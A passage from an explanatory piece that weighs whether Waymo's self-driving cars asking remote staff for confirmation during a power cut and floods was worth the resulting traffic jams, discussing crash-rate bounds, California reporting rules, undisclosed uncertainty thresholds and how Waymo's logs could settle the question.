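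The 7,000 crossings don't settle this either. Waymo's account omits how many of them followed a confirmation and how many cars got stuck. Even if no crossing ended in a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which will give a better count of bad stops but won't show how many crashes were prevented by stopping.

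Companies also don't publish their uncertainty thresholds. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance publish numerical boundaries for their parking system, along with a method that combines current weather readings with uncertainty about the model and its data. The method estimates how likely the system is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. Nothing comparable is public for Waymo's cars, so outsiders don't know what level of uncertainty triggers a request for help. They also don't know whether Waymo's software uses anything like CVaR, so they can't tell from these events whether a better risk measure would have handled the floods or the dark signals without a limit.

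Waymo could answer part of the question from its own logs. For each confirmation request during the power cut, it could publish whether staff approved or changed the car's plan, and simulate what would have happened had the car not asked. If staff changed the plan in only 1 case in 1,000, the waiting was mostly unnecessary. If they changed it in 1 case in 20 and the simulations showed collisions, asking may have been worth the traffic jams.
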